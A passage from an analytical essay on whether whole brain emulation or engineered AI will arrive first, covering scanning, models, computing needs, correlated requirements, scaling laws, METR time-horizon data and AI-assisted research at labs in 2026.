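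Errors in a learning rule can also build up. Suppose a rule makes a synapse an extra 1% stronger every hour. After ten seconds the error would be undetectable, but after a week the synapse would be more than five times too strong. A model could therefore pass every test lasting a few seconds and still fail at learning. Real brains keep such changes in check, and an emulation would have to reproduce the mechanisms that do this.

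### Was the worm too hard, or did too few people try?

Optimists can reasonably reply that for most of the forty years the worm has gone without an emulation, nobody could collect the necessary data. Biologists first used optogenetics in worms in 2005, and they had no reliable way to tell the worm's neurons apart by colour until 2021. A strain that lets researchers activate neurons with light while recording the others became available only in 2023. Even Randi and colleagues' atlas covers only about a quarter of the worm's roughly 90,000 directed pairs of neurons.

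Few people have tried, either. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, for any species. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, argued in 2021 that work on the worm needed a large institute of its own because no single laboratory has all the skills. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed perturbing every neuron in the worm to work out how each responds to its inputs. They expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments, which is a lot for one laboratory but modest for a large scientific project. In May 2026 the Allen Institute gave a range of three to eight years for emulating a fruit fly or a zebrafish, matching Schons's range for the fly.

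The fly supports the claim of neglect, because Shiu and colleagues published their model in the same month as the FlyWire connectome, not decades later. But fly researchers already knew what many neurons do, and the worm may be unusually hard to model from its wiring because it relies heavily on neuropeptides and non-spiking neurons. Like the worm models, the fly models also leave out most neuromodulators and nearly all learning.

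A wiring diagram and ample computing power did not produce an emulation of the worm, so models are a separate requirement. The worm is much weaker evidence about how long good models will take. Neglect probably explains a large part of the forty-year delay, but not why learning remains so hard to model even in the better-studied fly. Haspel and colleagues' experiment would help to separate the effects of neglect from the difficulty of the problem. If a model built from complete perturbation data still couldn't learn as a worm does, neglect would no longer be a good explanation for the delay.

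## Do the requirements tend to be met together?

The requirements tend to be met together only partly. Scanning and models depend on the same unanswered question about the brain, draw on the same small budgets and use many of the same tools, so progress on one makes progress on the other more likely. Computing power has weaker links to both. Some of the work also has to happen in sequence, which adds a delay even when progress on the requirements is correlated.

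The dates when the requirements are met can be correlated for two reasons. They may all depend on a fact nobody knows yet, such as how much detail an emulation needs, or progress on one requirement may speed up another. If progress in scanning speeds up models, funding scanning brings both forward. Funders can't use a shared unknown in the same way, because research can reveal how much detail an emulation needs but can't change it.

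### How much detail an emulation needs

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail, from models of whole mental functions down to quantum physics. They estimate computing needs for eight of them, assuming a human brain running in real time.

| Level | What the model tracks | Updates per second | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 100 | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
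| 4 | Each neuron's spikes and the state of its synapses | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in parts of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10,000 | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| 7 | Also concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10,000 | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10,000 | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
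| 9 | Also where those complexes sit in the cell | 1 million | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

In the workshop poll, most participants chose levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first.

The computing power needed varies enormously with the level of emulation. If performance per dollar keeps growing tenfold every 5.8 years, needing level 5 instead of level 4 delays affordable hardware by about 23 years, and needing level 6 adds another 17. The delay between levels 4 and 5 may be shorter in practice, because memory limits brain simulations more than arithmetic does, and level 5 needs only a quarter more memory than level 4.

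The effect on scanning is smaller. The workshop's target resolution was the same for all of levels 4 to 6, but the chemistry that the scan has to reveal changes between levels. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, expansion microscopy can label four to six kinds of protein in one pass and up to 20 in repeated rounds, and each extra round adds time and cost. Schons warns in his essay for Asimov Press that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels, which would require a new technique.

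The effect on models is harder to predict. A finer model is harder to build in that it has more numbers to measure, but Sandberg and Bostrom point out that coarser levels require more understanding. Physicists know how molecules move, but nobody fully knows what a brain region computes. To replace thousands of molecules with one equation, someone has to find that equation. So if a coarse level is enough, scanning and computing become much easier, and modelling probably becomes somewhat easier.

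The level of detail needed may also depend on what the emulation has to do. The LessWrong memo argues that the brain's moment-to-moment activity is robust, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. Learning seems more delicate. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of memories, and a change to a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that an emulation able to learn a job needs more molecular detail than one that only has to hold a short conversation. Benzodiazepines strengthen inhibition, for example, and a model could represent that by changing the strength of inhibitory synapses, without tracking any molecules.

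### Money and a common start

Sandberg and Bostrom sort the technologies by who pays for them. Commercial markets fund computers, while research grants and niche applications fund microscopy, image processing and computational neuroscience. Support is weakest for the few tasks with little use outside emulation, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks or working out a synapse's properties from its image.

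A surge of interest in emulation would therefore advance scanning and models together. It would hardly affect computing power, which AI companies already buy on a far larger scale. Extra money would also speed up scanning more than models, because buying microscopes is easier than filling gaps in our understanding of the brain. Even if industrial work on both began in the same year, as Sandberg's forecasting model assumes, one could be finished decades before the other.

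Today's budgets may even widen the gaps between the dates when the requirements are met. The LessWrong memo puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Proofreading a connectome and recording brain activity compete for that money and for the field's few people, so a group doing one is probably not also doing the other. A billion dollars wouldn't fix this quickly, because new laboratories take years to build and staff.

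A convincing fly emulation could attract investors to the whole field. But Sandberg and Bostrom warn that when one area lags, the others face less demand for their results and receive less funding.

### Shared tools

Machine learning is probably the strongest causal link between the requirements. It already traces neurons through scans, and it now helps to fit models too. New simulation software can calculate how a small change to each of a model's parameters would affect its error, as engineers do when they train neural networks. Zanichelli and colleagues add that one graphics chip can now simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system, so brain modellers can use hardware that companies developed for games and AI.

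In a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome went further and called for a "fully differentiable" pipeline. Researchers could then use errors in the finished model to correct every earlier step, including the reading of the scan.

Cheaper computing could also provide data for models. To learn how synapses change, researchers can grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them and examine the result, or simulate a synapse molecule by molecule. The LessWrong memo estimates that each simulated measurement currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. If experiments kept the same price and computing got ten times cheaper every 5.8 years, the two would cost the same in about 17 to 23 years, or sooner with better algorithms.

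But a shared tool doesn't speed up everything equally. Suppose a project needs ten years of image analysis and model fitting and ten years of work with tissue, one after the other. Software that does the analysis 100 times faster cuts the total from 20 years to 10.1. After that, even infinitely fast software would save only about another month.

Schons raises a similar objection in his Asimov Press essay. He expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across a pipeline of dozens of interdependent steps, because chemistry and physics limit how fast many of those steps can go.

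### Trading a better scan for a simpler model

A scan and a model can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, a chemical label would have prevented the transmitter error in the fly simulation described earlier. Conversely, a model that can predict a synapse's receptors from its shape removes the need to label those receptors throughout the brain.

Better models can also save computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that early emulations may have to include more detail than later ones, because researchers won't yet know what they can safely leave out.

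A model can fill in only what brains have in common, such as how a certain type of cell usually behaves. The scan has to show which synapses one person's experiences strengthened, so better models might reduce the need for chemical labels but not the need to trace the wiring.

In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 online discussion, Sandberg describes a test called the "neural pretty-printer", which could measure how much information missing from scans a model can replace. Researchers would take an artificial network whose workings they know, convert it into realistic simulated neurons and produce fake scans of the result. They would then try to recover the original network from the scans, which they could first blur or strip of some labels.

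### Davidad's plan

The discussion was mainly about a plan by David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad. The plan relies on these links, and he had presented it at the Foresight Institute workshop that May. He thought it might produce human emulations before 2040 with unlimited funding.

Dalrymple first considers how much detail a scan must capture. People react quickly, so each neuron must respond more quickly still. Chemicals have too little time to drift further than the gap at a synapse, so signals that travel further must be electrical. Electrical signals in tissue depend on voltage differences across cell membranes. He concludes that a scan must show how densely each of perhaps dozens of kinds of protein is packed into the membranes, but can omit most of the rest of the cell.

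Expansion microscopy would reveal these proteins with coloured tags. To learn what the proteins do, researchers would grow *organoids*, small clusters of human neurons, and record the living neurons' activity. They would then scan the same organoids and train AI to predict the activity from the scans. This would produce a method for turning scans into models before anyone scanned a whole human brain. Asked how he would spend a billion dollars, Dalrymple proposed separate teams working at the same time on protein tags, X-ray imaging, organoids, machine learning and other areas.

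His cost estimates illustrate how much a better model could save. Expanding a human brain 11-fold in each direction gives it a volume of about 1.9 cubic metres. Imaging that volume in ten years would take 600,000 light microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. If the shapes of cells and synapses turn out to predict their proteins, researchers could label small samples from each brain region, learn the relationship, and scan the whole brain with X-rays, which are much faster but can't distinguish many tags. That would need about 300 X-ray stations at particle accelerators and cost about $3 billion.

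The cheaper route assumes that X-ray imaging becomes ten times faster. It also still requires the hardest chemistry, because researchers have to label the proteins in some tissue to find out whether shape predicts them. Dalrymple thought labeling enough kinds of protein was the step most likely to fail.

Sandberg was more worried about the cycle of experiment, scan and simulation. If a simulated organoid behaves differently from the real one, the fault could be in the software, the scan, the recording or something nobody thought to measure. A flexible model can fit the data anyway, which hides the fault. Lisa Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that lessons from small pieces of tissue would apply to a whole brain, where each region depends on signals from others.

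Commenters disputed the argument from speed. They said it may apply to reactions that take seconds, but people also think and learn over minutes, days and weeks, which leaves plenty of time for slower chemistry. One commenter noted that some learning in the worm depends on proteins inside individual neurons. Dalrymple agreed that emulations made by any process he knew of probably couldn't learn or form memories, and he was no longer pursuing the plan.

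Byrnes (2023) wrote *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* in response to the discussion. In the comments on the post, he expects emulations, if they come at all, to come from reverse engineering, which means working out what the brain's parts do. If he is right, models need theoretical advances that better scans and faster computers might not bring, and the links the plan relies on are weaker than Dalrymple hoped.

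### What keeps the dates apart

Many of the biggest uncertainties affect only one requirement each. Dalrymple's figures imply that a human brain would take 6 million microscope-years to image. The LessWrong memo estimates 900,000 with a more recent method, and 16,000 if someone combines that method with faster optics. A breakthrough in optics could bring scanning forward by many years, but it would not help researchers understand how synapses learn.

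The cost of developing the models is also uncertain because, according to the memo, it isn't clear how many measurements researchers need to work out the rules by which neurons change. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion.

Even the level of detail an emulation needs doesn't always affect the requirements together. Dalrymple gave a 30% chance that glia would be an obstacle. Renaud Jolivet of Maastricht University told the Foresight Institute workshop that researchers lack computational models of glia. If glia matter, models become much harder to build, but scanning changes less because any whole-brain scan already covers the glia.

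Some work with biological tissue also takes time that neither more machines nor faster software can shorten. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature, and chemical preparation for a brain scan takes several weeks.

Scanning also destroys the brain whose activity modellers want to record, so they have to record first and can't go back for a measurement they missed. Schons reports in his Asimov Press essay that the zebrafish dataset that pairs recorded activity with structure took hundreds of attempts.

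Larger brains make this harder. Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers can image preserved tissue for as long as they like, but can record from a living brain only to a limited depth and for a limited time. Better scanning therefore will not automatically lead to better models.

### When one step has to wait for another

The earlier calculations assumed that work on every requirement can go on at the same time. If one requirement takes 15 years and another takes 10, both are met after 15 years. But if work on the second can't begin until the first is met, the total is 25 years.

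A dependence like this can look like a strong correlation. Suppose the date when models will be ready has a standard deviation of 15 years. A human scan starts on that date and takes ten years on average, with a standard deviation of five. The two finishing dates then have a correlation of about 0.95, because any delay in the models also delays the scan. But the scan still adds ten years to the wait on average. A high correlation shortens the wait only if the two requirements can be met in parallel.

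Most of the research can run in parallel. Sandberg and Bostrom found few cases where one technology has to be complete before work on another can begin. Scanning comes to depend on modelling near the end, when someone has to decide whether to scan a human brain. A failed scan can't be repeated on the same brain, and without a working model nobody can tell in advance which molecules the scan has to show.

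The LessWrong memo therefore puts the last steps in order. Researchers first work out the rules by which neurons behave and change. They then scan and emulate at least one mouse, compare the emulation's behaviour with a real mouse's, and fix what went wrong. They scan a human only after that. For the animal stage, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation remembers the training.

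The memo allows 3 to 12 months for the rules, 2 to 4 for the mouse and 2 to 4 for the human scan. These would take 7 to 20 months in sequence, or 3 to 12 if they could all run at once. But these figures assume that advanced AI has already removed all but the physical obstacles, and that the project has about $10 billion for equipment. Without that help, each stage would probably take years. Even Schons's optimistic dates put roughly a decade or more between the first mouse emulation and the first human one.

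Money can shorten the wait. By the memo's estimate, 16,000 fast microscopes could scan a human brain in a year, and 64,000 could do it in three months. A project could also build its microscopes during the animal tests. In the discussion of Dalrymple's plan, Sandberg suggested starting with six microscopes and adding ten times as many whenever a stage succeeds. He also warned that a faster project is more likely to overlook something and have to repeat much of the work.

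### How much of the penalty survives

Nobody can measure the correlations between the three requirements until a human brain has been emulated, so the figures below are rough judgements based on the links described above. The last column uses the earlier formula, in which a correlation of r between two requirements multiplies the delay from needing both by √(1 − r).

| Pair | Main links | Main reasons they differ | Correlation | Delay that survives |
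|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning and models | Level of detail, funding, machine learning, substitution | Recording living brains, rules for learning | About 0.5 | About 70% |
| Models and computing power | Level of detail, AI hardware and software, simulated experiments | Gaps in understanding that faster chips don't fill | About 0.3 | About 85% |
| Scanning and computing power | Level of detail | Separate funding, physical work with tissue | About 0.3 | About 85% |

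With these correlations, needing all three requirements delays emulation by about ten years in the earlier worked example, compared with 13 if they were independent. Raising or lowering all three correlations by 0.2 changes the delay by less than two years. The chance of having all three by their shared expected date is about 22%, compared with 12.5% if they were independent and 50% for a single requirement. By either measure, the penalty for needing all three is roughly three quarters of what it would be if they were independent.

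Learning the right level of detail would move all three dates earlier or later, perhaps by decades, but it would not reduce this delay much, because the delay comes from uncertainties that the requirements don't share.

The three dates are also unlikely to be as close together as in the example. If level 4 is enough, computing power will probably be ready first, and scanning and models will determine when emulation arrives. If those two have the same expected date and a correlation of 0.5, needing both adds about six years. That assumes work on both can proceed at the same time. If the human scan can't start until the models have worked in a mouse, and then takes a decade, doing the work in sequence adds more delay than the imperfect correlation does.

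## Can engineered AI advance on one front alone?

Engineered AI gains from progress on almost any front, but there is little evidence that progress on one front alone could give it transformative capability. The premise that it can advance on any single front combines three claims: that engineered AI has fewer requirements than emulation, that plenty of one input (mainly computing power, data or algorithms) can make up for a shortage of the others, and that there are several independent routes to success.

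### What each claim would be worth

Suppose every requirement on either side is equally hard, and the dates when they are met are independent draws from the same distribution. Every order of the dates is then equally likely, whatever the distribution. The chance that emulation comes first is the share of orders in which its three requirements are all met before engineered AI arrives.

If engineered AI has a single requirement, emulation comes first only if that requirement is met after all three of emulation's, which has a chance of 1/4. If AI needs two things together, emulation comes first if either of them is the last of the five to be met, which has a chance of 2/5. If AI needs three things together, the chance is 3/6, or 1/2.

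With three alternative routes, AI arrives as soon as one succeeds, so emulation arrives first only if it meets all three of its requirements before then. Emulation's three dates can occupy the six places in the order in 20 ways. Only one puts them in the first three places, so the chance that emulation arrives first is 1/20.

| What engineered AI needs | Chance that emulation comes first |
|---|---|
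| Any one of three advances | 1/20 |
| Any one of two advances | 1/10 |
| One particular advance | 1/4 |
| Two advances together | 2/5 |
| Three advances together | 1/2 |

Having fewer requirements is therefore a modest advantage, while having several independent routes is a large one. How much substitution helps AI depends on how fully computing power and algorithms can replace each other. If they can't at all, AI needs both, and the chance that emulation arrives first is 2/5. If enough of either would be sufficient, they are alternative routes and the chance falls to 1/10.

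Correlation among emulation's own requirements raises its chance of arriving first from 1/4 to about 31%, using the correlations estimated in the previous section and assuming that the dates follow a bell curve.

The assumption of equal difficulty matters more. In the earlier worked example, where each date had a standard deviation of 15 years, the two technologies would be equally likely to arrive first if AI's single requirement were expected to be met about 13 years later than each of emulation's three.

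### Chips, data and algorithms

The leading AI systems have needed chips, data and algorithms together. A common formula for how well a language model predicts text is

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns), D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model can avoid. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. A bigger model shrinks only A / N^α, and more text shrinks only B / D^β. Even an infinitely large model trained on a fixed amount of text would have an error of E + B / D^β, so bringing the error close to E requires both a bigger model and more text.

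The contribution of algorithms is harder to isolate. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), analysed hundreds of past systems and estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. This seems to imply that a developer could have made enormous progress on the same computer through better algorithms alone.

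In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by undoing improvements one at a time in a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and measuring how much more computing power it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements had cut the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, had cut it by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7. Adding published estimates for improvements they didn't test still left the total below 100.

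Next they trained Transformers and LSTMs of various sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy accuracy target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated this to a 352-fold advantage at 2023 computing budgets. Including other improvements, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more at large scale, contributed 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

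Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for someone limited to a small computer, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the same period, and that hardware improves about 32-fold in a decade. So most of the well-known gain from algorithms was available only to developers who were also buying far more computing power.

They extrapolated the trend a long way, from models with at most 29 million parameters to training runs of about 10²² operations. They also included no innovations after 2023, which leaves out most of the recent work on reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Ho and colleagues had looked for gains that depend on scale and found them negligible. But newer algorithms and bigger computers tend to arrive together in historical data, so controlled experiments are better evidence on this point.

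*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but explains it differently. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they had large computers to work with. If computing power had stopped growing, they might have looked for and found algorithms that work well at small scale.

The same paper contrasts two formulas for AI capability C, where A now stands for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute (the computing power spent on training). The usual one is C = A × T. An extreme version of scale dependence is C = min(A, T) × T. Start with A and T both equal to 1:

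| Change | Usual formula | Extreme version |
|---|---|---|
| Double algorithms only | 2 | 1 |
| Double training compute only | 2 | 2 |
| Double both | 4 | 4 |

The strongest form of the single-front claim follows from the usual formula, in which enough computing power or good enough algorithms could reach any level of capability alone. At the opposite extreme, better algorithms achieve nothing until there is enough computing power to use them. The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues supports a position between the two, at least up to 2023.

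### Can research labour replace computing power?

AI research needs people to think of ideas and computers to test them. If AI systems could do the thinking, research labour might become abundant while computing power kept growing at its usual pace. How much this would speed up progress depends on how readily one input can replace the other, which is measured by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies use σ% more computing per researcher. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits what the other can do.

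Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the wages, staff numbers and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 data points, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline model gave σ = 2.58, which would mean that labour substitutes well for computing. Their second model assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the latest systems, so experiments become more expensive as the systems grow. It gave σ = −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

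These estimates imply very different growth in research effort. If labour and computing start out equally important, and labour grows 100-fold while computing stays fixed, effective research effort grows about 35-fold with σ = 2.58 and not at all with σ = 0.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. If the baseline estimate were correct, adding training compute to the analysis shouldn't have changed the answer, but it did.

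Newer evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, draws on the company's internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

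Progress in AI sped up even though only research labour, not computing power, had begun to grow faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. He still thinks that computing power could become a bottleneck later, and that progress might slow a great deal if the best new algorithms only work at larger scales.

People could be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers a case where AI can do a share α of research tasks and only people can do the rest. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity can't exceed

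human labour / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how well research tasks can substitute for one another, and is below 1. If σ is 0.5, automating half the tasks can raise capacity at most fourfold, and automating 90% at most 100-fold. So the last few tasks that need people greatly limit capacity, but partial automation can still bring large gains.

AI labour also depends on computer chips. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers run up computing bills of $23,000 a day on coding agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. When such agents replace human researchers, the project depends more on computing power.

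### Do the routes succeed or fail together?

Developers can improve AI by training larger models, adding reinforcement learning, or letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, though it made the models more expensive to run. But companies usually apply all these methods to the same kind of Transformer, on the same kind of chips. A long chip shortage would slow all of them, so they are far from independent.

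Brain-like AI is a more distinct route because it could draw on neuroscience if ordinary AI research got stuck. It would still need hardware, which Eth identifies as one of its two main requirements, along with neuroscience.

Counting orders again gives the value of such a backup. Suppose AI needs hardware plus either of two kinds of research, and all six requirements are equally hard and met at independent dates. Hardware has a 1/6 chance of coming last of the six, and emulation then arrives first. If one kind of research comes last, AI needs only hardware and the other kind, so emulation's chance is 2/5, as in the table. Either kind could come last, so emulation's total chance is 1/6 + 2 × 1/6 × 2/5 = 3/10. The backup lowers emulation's chance from 40% to 30%, which is still far above the 5% it would have if AI had three independent routes.

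Engineered AI also gains somewhat because progress on each of its two requirements speeds up the other. Eth points out that faster computers let researchers test more algorithms, and better algorithms help engineers design chips. If the two requirements were always met together, they would count as one, and emulation's chance of arriving first would be 1/4.

### Hanson's case for many separate advances

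Robin Hanson rejects the premise that engineered AI can advance on one front alone. He thinks minds contain far more than we notice from the inside, so matching them will take many separate advances. If engineered AI needed 30 independent advances, each as hard as one of emulation's three requirements, emulation would have a 30/33 chance, or 91%, of coming first.

Hanson's evidence is an informal survey, which he described in *AI Progress Estimate* in 2012. He asked researchers with 20 years in the field what share of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in that time. His own guess, for work on probability, was 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. He kept asking, and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* reports that most answers were below 10%. Only one respondent, from the slowest subfield,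 had seen progress accelerate.

Hanson's sample was small, and he gathered it in various social settings. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compares his survey with a larger 2016 survey of AI experts that asked similar questions. Extrapolating the typical answer gives 372 years for Hanson's survey and 36 for the larger one.

The method also depends heavily on assuming a steady pace. A subfield that covered 10% of the distance in 20 years needs another 180 years at the same speed, but less than 25 if its speed doubles every five years.

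Counting subfields raises the same problem as counting emulation's requirements. Thirty subfields are 30 separate requirements only if each needs its own breakthrough. Language models have advanced translation, programming and question answering together, although researchers once worked on these largely separately. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the gains in efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale. When one advance improves many subfields at once, their completion dates become highly correlated, which lowers the effective number of requirements.

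In 1983 Hanson left graduate school for Silicon Valley because new demonstrations had convinced him that human-level AI was near. He told The Blaze that similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and that AGI probably won't arrive until 2150. That is more than a century away, though sooner than his survey implied. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that progress rarely comes in big jumps. Since nobody knows how much research remains, he sees no good reason to think we are five years from the goal rather than halfway there.

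### The record to late 2026

Progress since then has been much faster than a steady pace. METR measures it by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In METR's original plot, the horizon of the best models doubled every four months, or grew eightfold each year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that adds much longer tasks, found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

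Two reanalyses suggest the trend is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. This never changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Recent models' horizons are already well beyond 30 minutes, so this effect can't explain their latest gains.

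Most of the tasks are in software, and a computer can check the answers. The results are weaker where success takes judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI ability, but its staff judged none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Real work inside AI companies is messier than METR's tasks. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. Naam's figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) imply that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while an extrapolation of METR's trend gives nearly 27 hours.

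Naam's objection matters most if the horizon on real work is also growing slowly, as he argues. A 12-minute horizon that doubled every four months would still reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about four and a half years. But he compares OpenAI's figures only from June to October 2026, which is a short period for judging a trend.

The companies also report how much of their own research AI now does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from general instructions while people supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the share had been below 1% in February, and none of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its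 internal records and had Claude rate how far AI had automated them, so Claude was assessing its own contribution.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

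This record counts heavily against Hanson's forecast, which assumes slow progress without acceleration. A date of 2150 can now be right only if progress stalls soon or the remaining abilities are vastly harder than those AI has already gained. His view that human-level AI needs many different abilities has held up better, since models that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting days still do badly at some kinds of judgement.

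### Needing one thing, or gaining from each

More computing power, more data, better algorithms and more research labour have each improved engineered AI, but the gains from one shrink or stop when the others lag too far behind. The evidence therefore does not support the claim that engineered AI needs only one of these inputs.

Engineered AI still has an advantage over emulation because it gains from each input. A slightly better language model is immediately useful, which helps pay for the next one. But improved brain scanning can't produce a working emulation if the models of cells and synapses aren't ready.

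In the ordering calculation, engineered AI looks most like a technology with two requirements that partly help each other, which gives emulation a chance of between 1/4 and 2/5 of coming first. The 1/20 chance that follows from three independent routes to AI has little support. But these odds treat every requirement as equally hard, and the record to late 2026 suggests that engineered AI is much closer to meeting its requirements. Suppose the dates for meeting emulation's three requirements each have a mean of 2060, the dates for AI's two each have a mean of 2040, and all five are independent with a standard deviation of 15 years. Emulation's chance of coming first is then about 7%, compared with 40% if all five dates had the same mean.

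## Would work on emulation produce AI first, or AI produce emulation?

Either could happen, but AI producing emulation looks much more likely. Neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI, so emulation research has probably not brought AI much closer. Advanced AI could speed up nearly everything emulation needs, but in that case AI would have come first.

Emulation and AI share computers, tools and some science, so their arrival dates are correlated. The odds at the end of the previous section were calculated as if the dates were independent.

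Correlation among emulation's own requirements makes emulation arrive earlier. Correlation between emulation and AI instead makes the technology that is expected first more certain to be first, because anything that speeds up both by the same amount leaves their order unchanged.

Suppose emulation's expected date is 20 years after AI's, and each date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years. If the dates are independent, emulation has a 17% chance of coming first. That chance falls to 9% if the dates have a correlation of 0.5, and to 2% if the correlation is 0.8, even though the expected dates stay the same.

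### When both need the same hardware

Suppose emulation needs hardware, scanning and models, and AI needs hardware and algorithms. The previous section's ordering method gave each technology its own hardware date. If both need the same hardware, there are only four dates, and each is equally likely to come last:

- If scanning or models come last (a chance of 1/2), AI already has everything it needs and arrives first.
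- If algorithms come last (1/4), emulation arrives first.
- If hardware comes last (1/4), both technologies arrive on the day it is ready, and they tie.

With separate hardware dates, emulation had a 40% chance of being first and AI had a 60% chance. Sharing the hardware requirement lowers emulation's chance to 25%, because emulation can no longer come first by having its hardware available before AI's. Even if emulation won half the ties, its chance would be 37.5%.

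The ties are unlikely to split evenly, because the two technologies need different amounts of hardware. The LessWrong memo estimates that running one emulation would take 20,000 H100s, enough to run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. If emulation needs even slightly more hardware than AI, AI comes first in every tie and has a 3/4 chance of coming first overall. But training an AI model can take more chips than running an emulation. If that means AI needs more hardware, emulation comes first in every tie and each technology has a 1/2 chance overall.

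### Spillover into brain-like AI

Sharing neuroscience with brain-like AI could be a much bigger handicap for emulation. If brain-like AI needs only hardware and good models, and emulation needs scanning as well, emulation can at best arrive at the same time. According to the *spillover* argument, something close to this is true, and work on emulation would produce brain-like AI along the way.

The argument worried people who wanted emulation to come first for safety reasons. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports that the vast majority of participants at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. But advances in hardware, imaging and computational neuroscience all speed up brain-like AI as well as emulation, so Salamon wanted to know which of the two each advance would speed up more.

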